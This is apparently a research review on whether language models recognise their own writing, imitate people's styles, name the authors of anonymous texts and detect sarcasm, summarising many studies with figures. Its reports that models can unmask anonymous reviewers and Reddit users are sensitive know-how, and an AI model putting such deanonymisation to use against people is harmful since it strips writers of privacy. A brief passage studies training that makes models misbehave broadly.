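This failure may not extend to styles such as pirate speech and official notices. Unlike those styles, a model's own style has no familiar name, because the training text predates the model and contains little prose labelled as its work. A model might detect every distinguishing feature of its own prose and still fail to attribute the prose to itself.

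### Greater confidence on its own text

A model can also show recognition in how it processes a text, without being asked who wrote it. *From Simulation to Enaction* (G. and Lindsey, 2026) measured the entropy of models' next-token predictions as the models read.

Researchers had Llama 3.1 70B and four other chat models answer the same 20 prompts, then had Llama read all the answers. Llama's entropy was lowest on its own answers. That could mean only that Llama writes predictable prose, so they had all five models read one another's answers. Every model had lower entropy on its own text than on any other model's.

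The gap depends on model size. Models with about 2 billion weights showed essentially none, while those with about 70 billion showed a gap of 0.1 to 0.4 nats per token. This is equivalent to the larger models having roughly 10% to 50% more equally likely options at each step in other models' text than in their own.

It also depends on training. The base version of Llama 3.1 70B read the chat version's answers with about the same entropy as everyone else's. OLMo 3, an open model with 32 billion weights, allows a finer comparison because its developers have released a version from each stage of training, and G. and Lindsey had each version read its own text:

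- The base model showed no gap.
- After supervised fine-tuning on requests and answers, the gap appeared, but only when the text stood where the assistant's reply normally goes. Elsewhere, the model had higher entropy on its own text than on other models'.
- After training on preferences between answers, the gap appeared wherever the text stood.
- A final stage, which rewarded correct answers to checkable problems, widened it.

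The first two stages of post-training do not require the model to practise on text it is producing at the time, so the effect can arise without such practice. G. and Lindsey found this surprising.

Part of the explanation is how models respond to surprise. The surprise of a token is its negative log-probability, and in text that a model samples from its own predictions, the average surprise at each step equals the entropy. G. and Lindsey added tokens of varying probability to a context and found that the next prediction changed roughly as follows:

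relative change in entropy ≈ a × (surprise − entropy) ÷ entropy + β

A token more surprising than expected makes the model less certain of what follows, and another model's prose contains more such tokens. The strength of this effect, the sensitivity a, was similar for the base and chat models. The constant β was close to zero for ordinary web text but strongly negative in chat format, where the model therefore became more certain even after a token exactly as surprising as expected.

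These results are averages over sets of answers, so they show that the model processes its own text differently, but not how accurately entropy could sort individual texts. A difference in entropy also doesn't show that the model can identify a text as its own.

A model that does judge whether it wrote a text may rely on something other than style. G. and Lindsey asked Llama to "think of a food" and describe it, but in some trials they inserted the start of an answer about haggis. Llama then had to report whether someone else had written the opening. In the five subject areas where this worked reliably, it gave the correct answer, "prefilled", a probability of 56% to 99%.

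As a model reads a prompt, it stores numbers for each token and uses them later. After Llama had answered, G. and Lindsey replaced the numbers stored for the open question with those for a direct request to describe haggis. The probability that Llama would label the answer "prefilled" fell below 1% in four of the five areas and to 16% in the other. The model had apparently compared the answer with a stored record of what it was going to write. When they applied only the part of the replacement along the model's internal representations of entropy and surprise, the label did not change. The rest of the replacement had the full effect.

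So the verdict did not depend on the signals that tracked entropy and surprise. It also had little to do with style, since an answer about haggis stands out because of its subject. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) likewise finds that models compare a text with their earlier intentions, and suggests this could be a basis for self-recognition. It could work within one conversation, but a model shown its own text in a new conversation has no earlier intention to compare it with.

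Self-recognition also seems connected to the assistant character that post-training creates. *Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment* (2026) examines models trained on narrow material that makes them misbehave broadly. In all but one case, this training reduced self-recognition to near chance. It may have done so by disturbing the character, but it could also have changed the models' prose or their ability to do the test.

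### Personas that judge one another's text

To test whether models recognise styles they imitate as well as the assistant's style, G. and Lindsey told all five of their models to write as pirates. Each model still had lower entropy on its own pirate answers than on the other models'. G. then tested explicit verdicts on imitated styles, but only with Llama 3.1 70B.

Llama summarised each of 30 news articles in one sentence as 22 different personas, including a pirate, a librarian, a dragon, a surfer, a noir detective and Shakespeare. An instruction of the form "You are a pirate" set each persona. Llama then judged who wrote the summaries, as each persona and as the plain assistant, answering "Me" or "Someone else". The claim rate is the average probability of "Me". Here, "the pirate" means Llama with the pirate instruction.

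The personas claimed their own summaries at an average rate of 0.78. For every set of 30 summaries, the persona that wrote it had the highest claim rate of all 23 judges, so choosing the persona with the highest rate would have identified the right author each time. This is good evidence that the model can recognise the styles it imitates, at least when we can compare many judges and average over many texts.

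A single judge is much less reliable. The pirate claimed the dragon's summaries as its own at a rate of 0.97, so its rate for summaries it did write could be at most 0.03 higher. The dragon claimed the pirate's at only 0.30. The dragon also claimed the poet's summaries at 0.96, while the poet claimed the dragon's at 0.18.

Most of the high rates fell within two groups. The pirate, dragon, poet, samurai, wizard, Shakespeare and valley girl often claimed one another's summaries. So did the assistant, librarian, professor, academic, philosopher, teenager, robot and alien. Claims across the two groups were rare. The alien's place in the second group suggests that the news summaries Llama writes as an alien are close to its ordinary prose.

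### The assistant as the only alternative

G. subtracted the model's entropy on each summary under the writer's instruction from its entropy under the assistant's instruction. When the plain assistant was the judge, it claimed summaries less often as this difference grew, with a correlation of −0.81 across the 22 personas. Its claim rate ranged from 0.89 for the librarian's summaries to 0.05 for the pirate's.

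The obvious extension is to compare any judge with the actual writer in the same way. It worked for judges close to the assistant, such as the professor and the librarian, but not for the pirate, the dragon or Shakespeare. For distinctive personas like these, the best predictor was

entropy with the assistant's instruction − entropy with the judge's instruction

on the same summary, whoever had written it. G. also tried each of the 22 personas in the assistant's place. For seven of the eight most distinctive judges, the assistant was among the three best choices out of 23, and no other persona did so well across them.

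G. suggests that the model carries out something like a likelihood-ratio test. When the model is playing a pirate and is asked whether it wrote a text, it compares how well the pirate and the assistant would have predicted the words. The pirate instruction lets it make the pirate's prediction, and it can always make the assistant's because every persona starts from the assistant. It has no instruction that would give it the dragon's prediction, and nobody has told it that a dragon might be the author.

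This is the comparison of a pirate prompt with a plain one, and it has the same weakness. Take some invented log-probabilities, in nats:

| Text | Pirate instruction | Dragon instruction | Assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dragon's summary | −115 | −100 | −140 |
| Pirate's summary | −100 | −132 | −130 |

The pirate predicts the dragon's summary 25 nats better than the assistant does, so it wrongly claims the summary as its own. The dragon predicts the pirate's summary 2 nats worse than the assistant does, so it doesn't claim it. This difference could arise if a pirate might plausibly use a dragon's grand, old-fashioned language, but a dragon would be unlikely to use nautical slang. If each judge were compared with the real author instead of the assistant, both would reject the other's text, the pirate by 15 nats and the dragon by 32. As with the history of piracy, the mistake comes from leaving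 the right alternative out of the comparison.

In a related experiment, Llama answered a question about the night sky as a noir detective, a pirate captain and a drill sergeant, and G. rescored the answers with a plain assistant instruction. Over the first 20 tokens, the average surprise was two to three times as high as with the original instruction, but by token 80 the ratio was much smaller. After a few lines of pirate talk, the model predicts more of it even with the plain instruction. Evidence therefore accumulates more slowly as the text goes on, and a long text provides less evidence than a calculation with a constant advantage per token would suggest.

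The likelihood-ratio account is a hypothesis. The evidence for it is correlational and comes from one model and 30 articles. Entropy is only a stand-in for the likelihood ratio, because it measures how uncertain the predictions were, not how probable the actual words were. G. tested the account by leaving out one judge at a time and predicting its claims from a rule fitted to the others. The correlation between predicted and actual claims averaged 0.47, so much of the variation remains unexplained. Llama also denied writing famous passages that it had memorised, even though its entropy on them was very low, so it must use other information.

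The assistant's false claims of authorship are the hardest to interpret. It claimed the librarian's summaries as its own (0.89) at least as often as those it had written with no persona (0.85 to 0.88), and was similarly confident about the base model's summaries. G. reads such a claim as meaning that the model could have produced the text. The claim is then a poor answer to who wrote the summary, but it is correct about style if the librarian really writes in the assistant's style.

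## Can a model recognise authors it cannot imitate?

A chatbot's default style makes it harder for a user to get it to write like somebody else. People who aren't famous are the hardest to imitate. Most people have habits in how they write emails or blog posts, but no short request like "write as a pirate" will reproduce them, so the user has to paste in samples and ask for more of the same.

### Imitating ordinary people

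Wang, Tripto and colleagues (2025), in *Catch Me If You Can?*, tested this on 400 people: 150 email writers at the company Enron, 100 bloggers, 100 Reddit users and 50 journalists. They had GPT-4.1 summarise about 40,000 texts by these people. Six other models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, then used each summary and five other texts by the same person to write a new version in that person's style. The summary fixed the content, so the new version and the original should have differed mainly in style. As a baseline, four of the six models also wrote versions from the summary alone.

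Wang and colleagues judged the imitations in four ways:

- A classifier trained on real texts listed the five likeliest authors of each imitation.
- A second classifier judged whether the imitation and the original had the same author.
- A statistical profile of each person's habits, such as word choice and syntax, measured how far the imitation was from their real writing.
- GPTZero, a commercial detector, judged whether a human or an AI had written the text.

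The table shows the percentage of cases in which the first classifier's five guesses included the right person. Gemini 2.0 Flash wrote the imitations.

| | News | Email | Reddit | Blogs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real texts | 94.9 | 79.8 | 89.7 | 95.5 |
| Imitations from five samples | 92.2 | 59.6 | 35.6 | 44.3 |
| Written from the summary alone | 87.7 | 28.9 | 19.1 | 19.6 |
| Guessing | 10.0 | 3.3 | 5.0 | 5.0 |

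Gemini's imitations of journalists scored very well, but they scored almost as well without any samples of the journalist's writing (the row below), probably because each journalist covers different subjects and the classifier relied on those. The samples clearly improved the imitations of emails, but they may have supplied names and sign-offs as well as style. They also helped with Reddit and blog posts, though the results were still far below those for real texts.

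The second classifier accepted informal writing less often. It accepted 96% of Gemini's emails as the work of the right person, but only 66% of its Reddit posts and 21% of its blog posts. It also accepted 86% of the emails that Gemini had written without samples, so the better results for news and email are weaker evidence of imitation than they seem.

In a smaller follow-up with three models, however, imitations of bloggers were closer to the right person's profile than to other people's 83% of the time, about the same as for real posts (82%). But a text can be closer to one profile than to the others and still be far from it. Measured by distance alone, real texts were closest to the profiles, followed by imitations from samples and then by versions written from the summary.

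GPTZero classified fewer than 1% of GPT-4o's blog posts as human. The best result for any model was 54%, for Gemini's emails. Giving the models ten samples instead of two hardly changed the results from the classifiers, the profiles or GPTZero. Choosing samples on the same subject as the target text made the results worse. The first classifier's success on emails fell from 69% to 36%, perhaps because the samples showed less of the person's range.

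No human readers took part, and all six models date from 2024 or 2025. The results show that models of that period could not reliably imitate an ordinary person's writing from a few samples. They don't show whether the models failed to detect the person's habits or detected them but couldn't reproduce them consistently.

### What training on an author's books changes

A model can imitate an author much better if it is trained on the author's work instead of just being given samples. Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025), in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, compared AI imitations with imitations by graduates of leading American creative-writing programmes. Both imitated 50 acclaimed authors, including Han Kang, Margaret Atwood and Salman Rushdie, in excerpts of at most 450 words.

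In the first condition, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro worked from instructions and examples in the prompt. In the second, the researchers fine-tuned ChatGPT (trained it further) on the complete works of each of 30 authors. Readers then saw an AI excerpt beside a human one, without knowing which was which, and chose which was closer to the author's style and which was better written. The readers were 28 people with the same creative-writing training and 516 other people with a college education.

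Chakrabarty and colleagues report odds ratios, which imply that readers chose the AI excerpt in roughly these percentages of pairs:

| Readers and question | AI with a prompt | AI after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Trained writers: closer to the author's style | 29 | 74 |
| General readers: closer to the author's style | 51 | 80 |
| Trained writers: better written | 27 | 58 |
| General readers: better written | 57 | 70 |

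Writing samples in a prompt affect a model's predictions only as context, and the model's habits from post-training still influence every word. Fine-tuning on an author's whole books repeatedly adjusts the weights to make the author's actual next word more probable, which teaches the model the author's habits and weakens its own.

The second effect may matter more. Pangram, another AI detector, flagged 97% of the prompted excerpts but only 3% of the fine-tuned ones. Among trained writers, cliché density accounted for about 16% of the link between looking machine-made and losing the comparison before fine-tuning, and almost none afterwards. Imitations were no better for authors with more text to train on, which also suggests that the main gain came from losing the chatbot's habits. But even the smallest training set was an author's complete works, so this doesn't show that a few pages would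 be enough.

Beating a human imitator is also easier than passing for the author. Readers compared the AI with trained writers imitating Atwood, not with unpublished work by Atwood herself. Still, the reversal shows that imitation, like recognition, depends on the method, so a failed imitation from a prompt is weak evidence that a model can't imitate an author.

### Naming the author of an unpublished text

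In 2026, the journalist Kelsey Piper gave Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 125 words from her unpublished column about a television series and asked who wrote them. Claude named her. ChatGPT named Matt Yglesias and Gemini named Scott Alexander, two other widely read writers. Piper describes the test in *I can never talk to an AI anonymously again*, published in The Argument.

Claude also named Piper as the author of a report on a pupil's schoolwork, a film review and a college application essay from 15 years earlier. It needed about 500 words to identify her from part of a fantasy novel. To make sure Claude wasn't reading her account details, she used a private mode, repeated the test through Anthropic's programming interface and had a friend run it on another computer.

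Claude could not name friends of Piper's who publish little. Given one friend's messages from a private chat group, it guessed Piper and another member of the group. Piper's explanation is that friends pick up one another's habits. A reader suggested instead that because Piper is known for asking models to guess authors, Claude may be likely to name her whenever someone asks it to identify an author. Only the reader's explanation implies that Claude would also name Piper for texts by people she has never met.

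Other bloggers who repeated the test on their own writing got mixed results. Claude identified one minor blogger from a passage about a sport the blogger had hardly mentioned online. Another person had four successes and four failures, and thought the successes depended more on subject than on style. When the minor blogger tried the next version, Opus 4.8, it refused more often and never gave the right name.

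Firmer evidence comes from a much larger study, *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author* (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues, 2026). The researchers collected 18,677 texts that were either private or newly published, so that models could not have memorised who wrote them. They gave each model one text at a time and asked for the author's name, without providing a list of candidates, writing samples for comparison or web access.

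The largest set contained 15,136 anonymous reviews of papers submitted to a machine-learning conference in 2020. The organisers had published a list of reviewers, but never the reviews or who wrote each one. Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released in November 2026, named the right reviewer for 55% of the reviews, which were written by 3,342 people. On a sample of these reviews, accuracy rose to 76% when the researchers added the published list of 3,672 names to the prompt. Fable also identified the username behind 31% of recent Reddit comments and the author of 32% of new stories.

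Repeating the question usually didn't change whether Fable was right. Over five runs on the Reddit comments, it was right every time on 25% of them and wrong every time on 63%. How the model is accessed matters more. Fable gave no answer for 323 of 1,258 comments through Anthropic's coding tool, but for only 14 through the API. Differences like this could explain some of the conflicting reports from bloggers.

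### Style, subject and fame

A model can name a text's author without recognising their style. A paper's narrow topic may suggest who wrote it, and a reviewer may reveal who they are by citing their own work. In a set of published reviews, Fable named 80% of the reviewers who had cited their own work, but only 17% of those who had not.

Desai and colleagues tested how often a model could identify an author from the subject alone. They took 34 recent papers on language technology and asked Claude Opus 5.5 to suggest two researchers who worked on the problem. It named one of the paper's authors 12% of the time when given five keywords, and 53% of the time when given the title and abstract. When given the whole text and asked who had written it, it answered correctly 76% of the time. For published reviews, it identified the reviewer only 2% of the time from the title and abstract of the reviewed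 paper, compared with 28% from the review itself.

These comparisons rule out the topic as the whole explanation, but a full text also contains more facts and opinions than an abstract. A better way to isolate style is to change the wording and keep the content. Desai and colleagues had Gemini 4 Argon rewrite texts to disguise the author's style, and then asked Opus 5.5 to name the author again. These are its success rates, in per cent:

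| | Original | Rewritten |
|---|---|---|
| Private reviews by six researchers | 41.2 | 15.6 |
| Reddit comments | 16.8 | 10.4 |
| Published reviews | 20.8 | 14.8 |
| Stories | 20.1 | 16.4 |
| Papers | 34.7 | 31.4 |

After the texts were rewritten, Opus lost more than half of its correct identifications on private reviews, so the original wording must have mattered a good deal. On papers it lost about a tenth, which suggests that it had relied mostly on content. This test separates style from content only approximately, because a rewrite can leave traces of the author's style and can also remove a revealing detail.

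Novelists return to the same themes as well as the same sentence patterns. This may explain the result for the stories, which is surprising if one expects fiction to depend most on style. When Fable attributed a new story to Joyce Carol Oates, it cited the story's subject matter as well as her habits of leaving out grammatical subjects and starting sentences with "For". Such explanations don't reliably show how the model reached its answer. Piper found that Claude's reasons for naming her were often nonsense, even when the name was right.

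A model can name a famous author more easily because more of their text is online to learn from, or because they are a more obvious guess. Obvious guesses are a serious problem in informal tests. The blogger dynomight asked ten chat models who had written a post that was not yet online. Two answered correctly and five named Scott Alexander. If Alexander had written the post, those five correct answers would have been very weak evidence that the models recognised his style.

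Fable doesn't seem to be guessing this way. It expressed at least 25% confidence in a quarter of its answers about public texts, and 87% of those answers were right. A model that attached famous names to everything would be wrong much more often. Guessing famous names also wouldn't identify most of the conference's reviewers, who are unknown outside their field.

Exposure still made a large difference. Fable named the author of 4% of the stories by people with no profile on the book-rating site Goodreads, but it named the author of all 34 stories by people with more than 10,000 ratings. On Reddit, its success rate ranged from 2% for accounts that had not posted in the same forum during an earlier year to 69% for those with more than 500 posts and comments.

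Models can predict whose writing they will recognise. Desai and colleagues gave Opus 5.5 only a name and asked it to rate how familiar the name was, from 0 to 3. This rating was a better predictor of which Reddit accounts the model could identify than the accounts' posting activity was (an AUROC of 0.89 compared with 0.78). The ability to identify people by their writing is therefore mostly limited to people whose writing the model has probably seen before.

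### What gives an author away

Researchers can more easily find out which features matter with a smaller model, because they can remove features from the text and measure the effect. In *Looking for the inner music*, Hicke and Mimno (2025) trained several models to identify which of 27 novelists had written a passage of 20 to 50 words. The two best, Llama 3 8B and Flan-T5 XL, were right more than half the time. On novels kept out of the training set, their accuracy fell to roughly 24%, about 6.5 times chance, so part of what they had learned was specific to particular books.

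Hicke and Mimno then altered the passages from these unseen novels. Shuffling the words made Flan-T5 less accurate than a simple classifier that ignores word order, so it must have depended heavily on that order. Hiding function words also lowered accuracy a lot, but hiding the same number of random words lowered it slightly more. Many earlier studies of authorship deliberately ignored less common words, but these models seem to have relied on them at least as much as on function words. Hiding names of people and places had a fairly small effect.

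Removing punctuation and capital letters made it a little harder for the models to identify authors, but made almost no difference in a separate test where they had learned to identify genres. Writers in the same genre are unlikely to all punctuate the same way. Pronouns were unusually important to Flan-T5 for both tasks.

The two models also reached similar scores in different ways. Before training on the task, Flan-T5 named the author of just one passage, while Llama named the author of 33% of the passages, including 88% of those by Dickens. Llama also did better on authors with longer Wikipedia pages, and Hicke and Mimno take this as a sign that it had memorised the books. After training, Llama's accuracy on Dickens fell to 44%, while its accuracy on the much less famous Marie Corelli rose from 1% to 62%. Training seems to have replaced some of what Llama remembered about famous books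 with knowledge of how less famous authors write.

### Why identifying can be easier than imitating

Suppose a columnist called Nora Pell has three rare habits. She starts paragraphs with "Anyhow", gives distances in furlongs and puts a semicolon before "but". Each habit appears on half of her pages and on 1% of everyone else's, independently of the others. A page of hers is then 50 × 50 × 50 = 125,000 times as likely as a page of someone else's to have all three. Even if she is one of 10,000 people who are otherwise equally likely to have written a page with all three, the odds are about 12.5 to 1 that it is hers, a probability of 93%. A reader can reach this conclusion without noticing anything else about her prose.

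A page with only two of the habits is much weaker evidence. Among 10,000 possible authors, the probability that Pell wrote it is about 11%. If there are only 100, it is 93% again. This is why Fable did better when it had a list of reviewers.

An imitator has to reproduce the three habits and the rest of her style. Suppose a page also has 40 less striking traits, from the length of her sentences to how she ends a paragraph, and a model gets each one right 95% of the time. If the errors are independent, it gets all 40 right on only 13% of pages (0.95⁴⁰). The other 87% contain at least one slip that somebody who knows her work well could notice.

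In *fable is good*, the novelist Robin Sloan writes that Fable can fit in with his eccentric way of writing code but can't match his prose. He thinks that would require simulating a whole person and their history. He points out that even a strange piece of code involves far fewer choices than a paragraph.

The rare habits can mislead an imitator too. A model that has learned all three may put them on every page, but Pell uses all three on only one page in eight. The first page would convince a reader who relies on these habits, and would look more like Pell's work than most of her real pages do. Ten such pages in a row would reveal the imitation, because the chance of Pell writing them is about one in a billion.

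To identify Pell, a model therefore needs only enough evidence to prefer her to the other candidates, but to imitate her, it must also avoid leaving evidence that she didn't write the page. In Wang and colleagues' study, imitations of bloggers were closer to the right blogger's profile than to other people's as often as real posts were, but the classifier that compared them directly with the originals rejected about four in five.

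A model identifying an author can also read the whole text and weigh the clues before it answers. For Reddit accounts that Fable rated as slightly familiar, its success rate rose from 8% at the lowest reasoning effort to 38% at the highest. Extra effort made no difference for very familiar accounts, which it already recognised nearly 90% of the time.

Identifying an author is easy only for a reader who already knows the author's habits. Three uses of "furlong" on a page don't help someone who has never read Pell, just as Claude could not name Piper's friends. Imitation from samples doesn't require this knowledge, since the user supplies the author's writing.

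### The same model in both roles

None of this shows that one model can recognise a particular author and fail to imitate the same author. Showing that would require testing the model on both tasks. Scott Alexander is a natural choice, because models know his blog well. The *'AI mode collapse' directory*, an annotated list of links by the essayist Gwern, includes a 2026 test by artifex0 of how closely models like Fable can copy Alexander's style, and gives the answer as "not very". But recognition is hard to test on him, because the chat models also attributed dynomight's post to him. A fair test would have to count how often a model names him for other people's essays.

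Dynomight's case suggests a link between recognising an author and imitating one. When a reader gave the base version of Llama 3.1 405B the post followed by the word "Author:", it produced dynomight's name with some extra letters. A friend who had tried to get various models to imitate dynomight found that using this same base model mattered most. Post-training may make models worse at both tasks, but one blogger's case and one friend's impression can't establish that.

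Desai and colleagues tested Opus 5.5 on both tasks, using 565 Reddit accounts. For each account, they gave it only the username and a forum and had it write two comments in that person's style. Opus then read each imitation and tried to name the account, as it had done with real comments.

| What Opus 5.5 could do with the account | Accounts | Named from at least one imitation |
|---|---|---|
| Rated it familiar and named it from real comments | 166 | 74 (45%) |
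| Rated it familiar but could not name it | 219 | 9 (4%) |
| Named it but did not rate it familiar | 31 | 5 (16%) |
| Neither | 149 | 0 |

Opus could name 197 of the accounts from real comments, but for 118 of them (60%), it recognised neither imitation. This is the best evidence here that a model can recognise people it can't imitate on request. It isn't conclusive, because a real comment contains what the person wanted to discuss, while Opus had to invent a subject. Opus might also have written better imitations with samples or fine-tuning.

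The reverse, imitating an account without recognising it, was much rarer. Of the 88 accounts that Opus imitated successfully by this measure, it had recognised 79 (90%) from real comments. Of the other 477, it had recognised only 25%. We would expect this if being able to imitate someone were good evidence of being able to recognise them.

However, this result is partly due to the test's design, which counted an imitation as a success only if Opus could name its target. A perfect imitation of someone Opus never recognises would have counted as a failure. Opus could also have named an account because the imitation mentioned one of that person's favourite subjects. Human readers who know the accounts, or a classifier trained on their real comments, would be better judges of whether Opus had captured how these people write.

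## Does producing sarcasm and jokes on demand make a model able to spot real ones?

Whether a comment is sarcastic depends on what its writer meant, which the words may not show. *Representational Similarity Alignment of Figurative Language in Humans and Large Language Models* (2026) lists "Thank you for the advice; it's exactly what I needed" among its sarcastic test sentences, though a grateful person could write the same thing. When a model is asked to write sarcasm, the request specifies the intention, which the model would have to infer when reading someone else's comment.

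### One remark, two weekends

A Twitter user once wrote, "Really happy that the weather has stayed like this for the whole weekend", without saying what the weather was like. Abu Farha, Wilson and colleagues (2022) report in *Sarcasm Detection is Way Too Easy!* that the user meant it sarcastically, but most of the readers they recruited took it as sincere.

Some invented figures show how much that matters. Suppose 10% of posts about weekend weather are sarcastic, whatever the weather, and half of all weekends are wet. The table shows how often people would word a post this way, and the resulting probability of sarcasm under Bayes' rule.

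| Weather | Among sarcastic posts | Among sincere posts | Likelihood ratio | Probability of sarcasm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wet | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 100 | 92% |
| Sunny | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 0.01 | 0.1% |
| Unknown | 1 in 2,000 | 1 in 2,000 | 1 | 10% |

The remark is 4.6 nats of evidence for sarcasm on a wet weekend and 4.6 nats against it on a sunny one. For a reader who doesn't know the weather, these cancel out, leaving only the base rate.

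More context can change the answer again. Suppose the weekend was wet, but the writer is a farmer whose land had gone two months without rain. That farmer might write this sincerely as often as sarcastically, which brings the probability back to 10%.

The ratio also depends on how likely a sincere person is to write these words in the rain, which has little to do with skill at sarcasm. A model could write excellent sarcasm about rain and still mistake the farmer's sincere remark for sarcasm, because it assigns too low a probability to anyone enjoying a downpour.

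A model that writes sarcasm on request can make it clear by including the context in the text. "Third day of rain, the tent is floating, best holiday ever" is obviously sarcastic wherever it appears. People often leave out details like the rain because their friends already know about them. Requested examples may therefore be easier to recognise than real ones, even when they are good sarcasm.

### What writers mean and what readers notice

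To find out what writers meant, Oprea and Magdy (2019), in *iSarcasm*, asked Twitter users for one sarcastic and three sincere tweets they had already posted. The users also explained the sarcastic tweet and rewrote it plainly. One user had thanked an author for being "so entertaining" at a book signing, and explained that the author had berated them there.

Three readers judged each tweet in the test set by majority vote. They missed 26 of the 87 sarcastic tweets, and 50 of the 111 tweets they called sarcastic were sincere. Agreement between any two readers was modest, with a kappa of 0.36 to 0.39.

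Researchers usually report results on sarcasm as an F-score. It combines precision, the share of flagged texts that really are sarcastic, with recall, the share of sarcastic texts that the detector flags:

F = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

The readers had a precision of 0.55 and a recall of 0.70, so their F-score was 0.62. Seven leading trained detectors of the time reached at most 0.36 on the same test, although the same designs had scored up to 0.87 on older datasets. The labels in those datasets came from hashtags such as #sarcasm or from readers' judgements, and the two often conflict. In one dataset, annotators who couldn't see the hashtags judged 58% of the tagged tweets to be sincere.

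Trained detectors later did about as well as people on this kind of test. Abu Farha and colleagues used 1,400 tweets labelled by their writers, 200 of them sarcastic. The best detector had an F-score of 0.605, compared with 0.613 for the majority vote of five readers and 0.523 for readers judging alone. The majority vote found more of the sarcastic tweets than the detector did (161 compared with 128), but it also wrongly flagged more sincere ones (164 compared with 95).

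The readers did far better when they saw a sarcastic tweet beside its writer's plain version and had to say which was sarcastic. Their majority vote was right 97% of the time, single readers 82% and the best detector 87%. The plain version shows what the writer meant, which is often unclear from a tweet on its own.

How well readers agree also depends on the material. *Generalizable Sarcasm Detection Is Just Around The Corner, Of Course!* (Jang and Frassinelli, 2024) compared four datasets. One of them, MUStARD, consists of scenes from television comedies such as *Friends*. Even with video, its annotators had a kappa of only 0.23 on most scenes. For their own dataset, Jang and Frassinelli asked 188 people to reply to imagined situations, such as a friend giving them a watering can when they own no plants. After writing all their replies, the participants rated how sarcastic they were, and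 other people rated the replies too. Detectors consistently did better when trained on the other people's ratings than on the writers' own. A likely reason is that writers also know what they were thinking, which the text may not show.

Readers' labels are a fairer test than writers' labels of whether a model that can produce sarcasm can also recognise it. People judge a model's sarcasm by how it reads, so its recognition should also be tested on sarcasm that readers can detect. If a model misses a sarcastic tweet that every reader takes as sincere, that is little evidence that it can't recognise sarcasm.

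### Chatbots against trained detectors

In 2024, large language models were generally worse at detecting sarcasm than much smaller models trained for the job. In *SarcasmBench*, Zhang, Zou and colleagues (2024) gave eleven large language models texts from six datasets and asked for a one-word verdict on each. They compared the results with smaller models, such as RoBERTa, that they had trained on each dataset's own examples. RoBERTa averaged an F-score of 0.71, and the large language models did worse overall.

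GPT-4 was the best of the prompted models and beat RoBERTa on some datasets. It scored 0.79 against RoBERTa's 0.70 on one set of posts from online debates, and 0.77 against 0.72 on one set of tweets. It scored lower than RoBERTa on two other sets of tweets, one of them labelled by the tweets' own writers. Only about one in six or seven tweets in those two sets was sarcastic. A trained detector can learn from its examples how common sarcasm is in a dataset, but a chatbot given only a question doesn't have that information, so it may flag too many tweets.

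A trained detector also learns patterns specific to its dataset, which may not hold elsewhere. Yi, Xia and Long (2025), in *Irony Detection, Reasoning and Understanding in Zero-shot Learning*, trained detectors on six datasets and tested each on all six. The BERT-based detectors scored 0.60 to 0.80 on unseen texts from their own dataset, but only 0.30 to 0.65 on texts from a different platform. RoBERTa's lead over the chatbots therefore shows that it had learned what counts as sarcasm in each dataset, but not that it would judge a comment from a new source better than they would.

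### Writing and recognising seven kinds

In *Sarc7*, Gao, Jeong and colleagues (2025) tested recognition and production of sarcasm using the same categories. They took 690 lines of dialogue from the MUStARD dataset, about half of them sarcastic, and sorted the sarcastic ones into seven types. Brooding sarcasm, for example, hides frustration behind politeness ("Sure, I'd love to stay late again"), and manic sarcasm is wildly over-enthusiastic. Four annotators settled each label, and a fifth then labelled everything independently.

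Five models had to label each line as one of the seven types of sarcasm or "not sarcasm", with the preceding dialogue for context. Without examples or special instructions, their accuracy ranged from 34% for Llama 4 Maverick to 51% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. But about 51% of the lines were not sarcastic, so a program that always answered "not sarcasm" would have done about as well as Claude. Claude reached the highest accuracy, 57%, when it reasoned step by step.

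The table shows how often Claude gave the right label with two prompts. One had it reason step by step, and the other had it compare the emotion of the line with that of the situation. The last column shows how often the fifth annotator agreed with the other four. All figures are percentages.

| Type | Claude, step by step | Claude, comparing emotions | Fifth annotator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-deprecating | 26 | 35 | 87 |
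| Brooding | 6 | 9 | 39 |
| Deadpan | 33 | 50 | 55 |
| Polite | 10 | 33 | 57 |
| Obnoxious | 25 | 39 | 67 |
| Raging | 25 | 42 | 71 |
| Manic | 20 | 20 | 75 |
| Not sarcasm | 91 | 66 | 95 |

These figures imply that Claude named the right type for about 22% of all the sarcastic lines with step-by-step reasoning and 38% when prompted to compare emotions. The fifth annotator did so for about 60%. The emotion prompt helped mainly by making Claude more likely to call any line sarcastic, which is why it also labelled a third of the sincere lines sarcastic.

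In the production test, Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote 100 sarcastic remarks from a plain prompt and another 100 from a detailed prompt that specified the emotion, the amount of shock, and how far the words should clash with the situation. A human rater judged 52 of the first hundred and 72 of the second to be of the requested type.

So Claude wrote the right type of sarcasm more often than it recognised it, which is the opposite of what we would expect if the claim were true. But the comparison favours production. Claude invented the conversations around its own remarks and could make the sarcasm clear, whereas the television scriptwriters could rely on an actor's voice and on the audience's knowledge of earlier episodes. Gao and colleagues also didn't ask Claude to classify its own remarks, which would have shown whether it has trouble with the categories or with other people's sarcasm. Claude's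 recognition score of 22% is also above the 12.5% expected from guessing among eight labels, so it is too far above chance to refute the strong form of the claim.

The weak form has a little support here. Brooding and manic sarcasm were the hardest to write and among the types Claude recognised least often. However, the dataset has only a few manic lines, and brooding sarcasm was also the hardest type for the human annotator, so that category may be vague.

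### Stock sarcasm

A model can write convincing individual lines of sarcasm without representing the range of ways people are sarcastic. In *Generating Faithful Synthetic Data with Large Language Models*, Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2023) asked ChatGPT 500 times for ten sarcastic and ten sincere texts. Three of the researchers read hundreds of the results alongside real sarcastic tweets. ChatGPT's texts covered only a few topics and kinds of sarcasm, often starting with "Oh" or "Wow", and the researchers could easily tell them from real ones. A classifier they trained to make the same distinction classified only 4% of ChatGPT's texts as real, compared with 95% of the real tweets.

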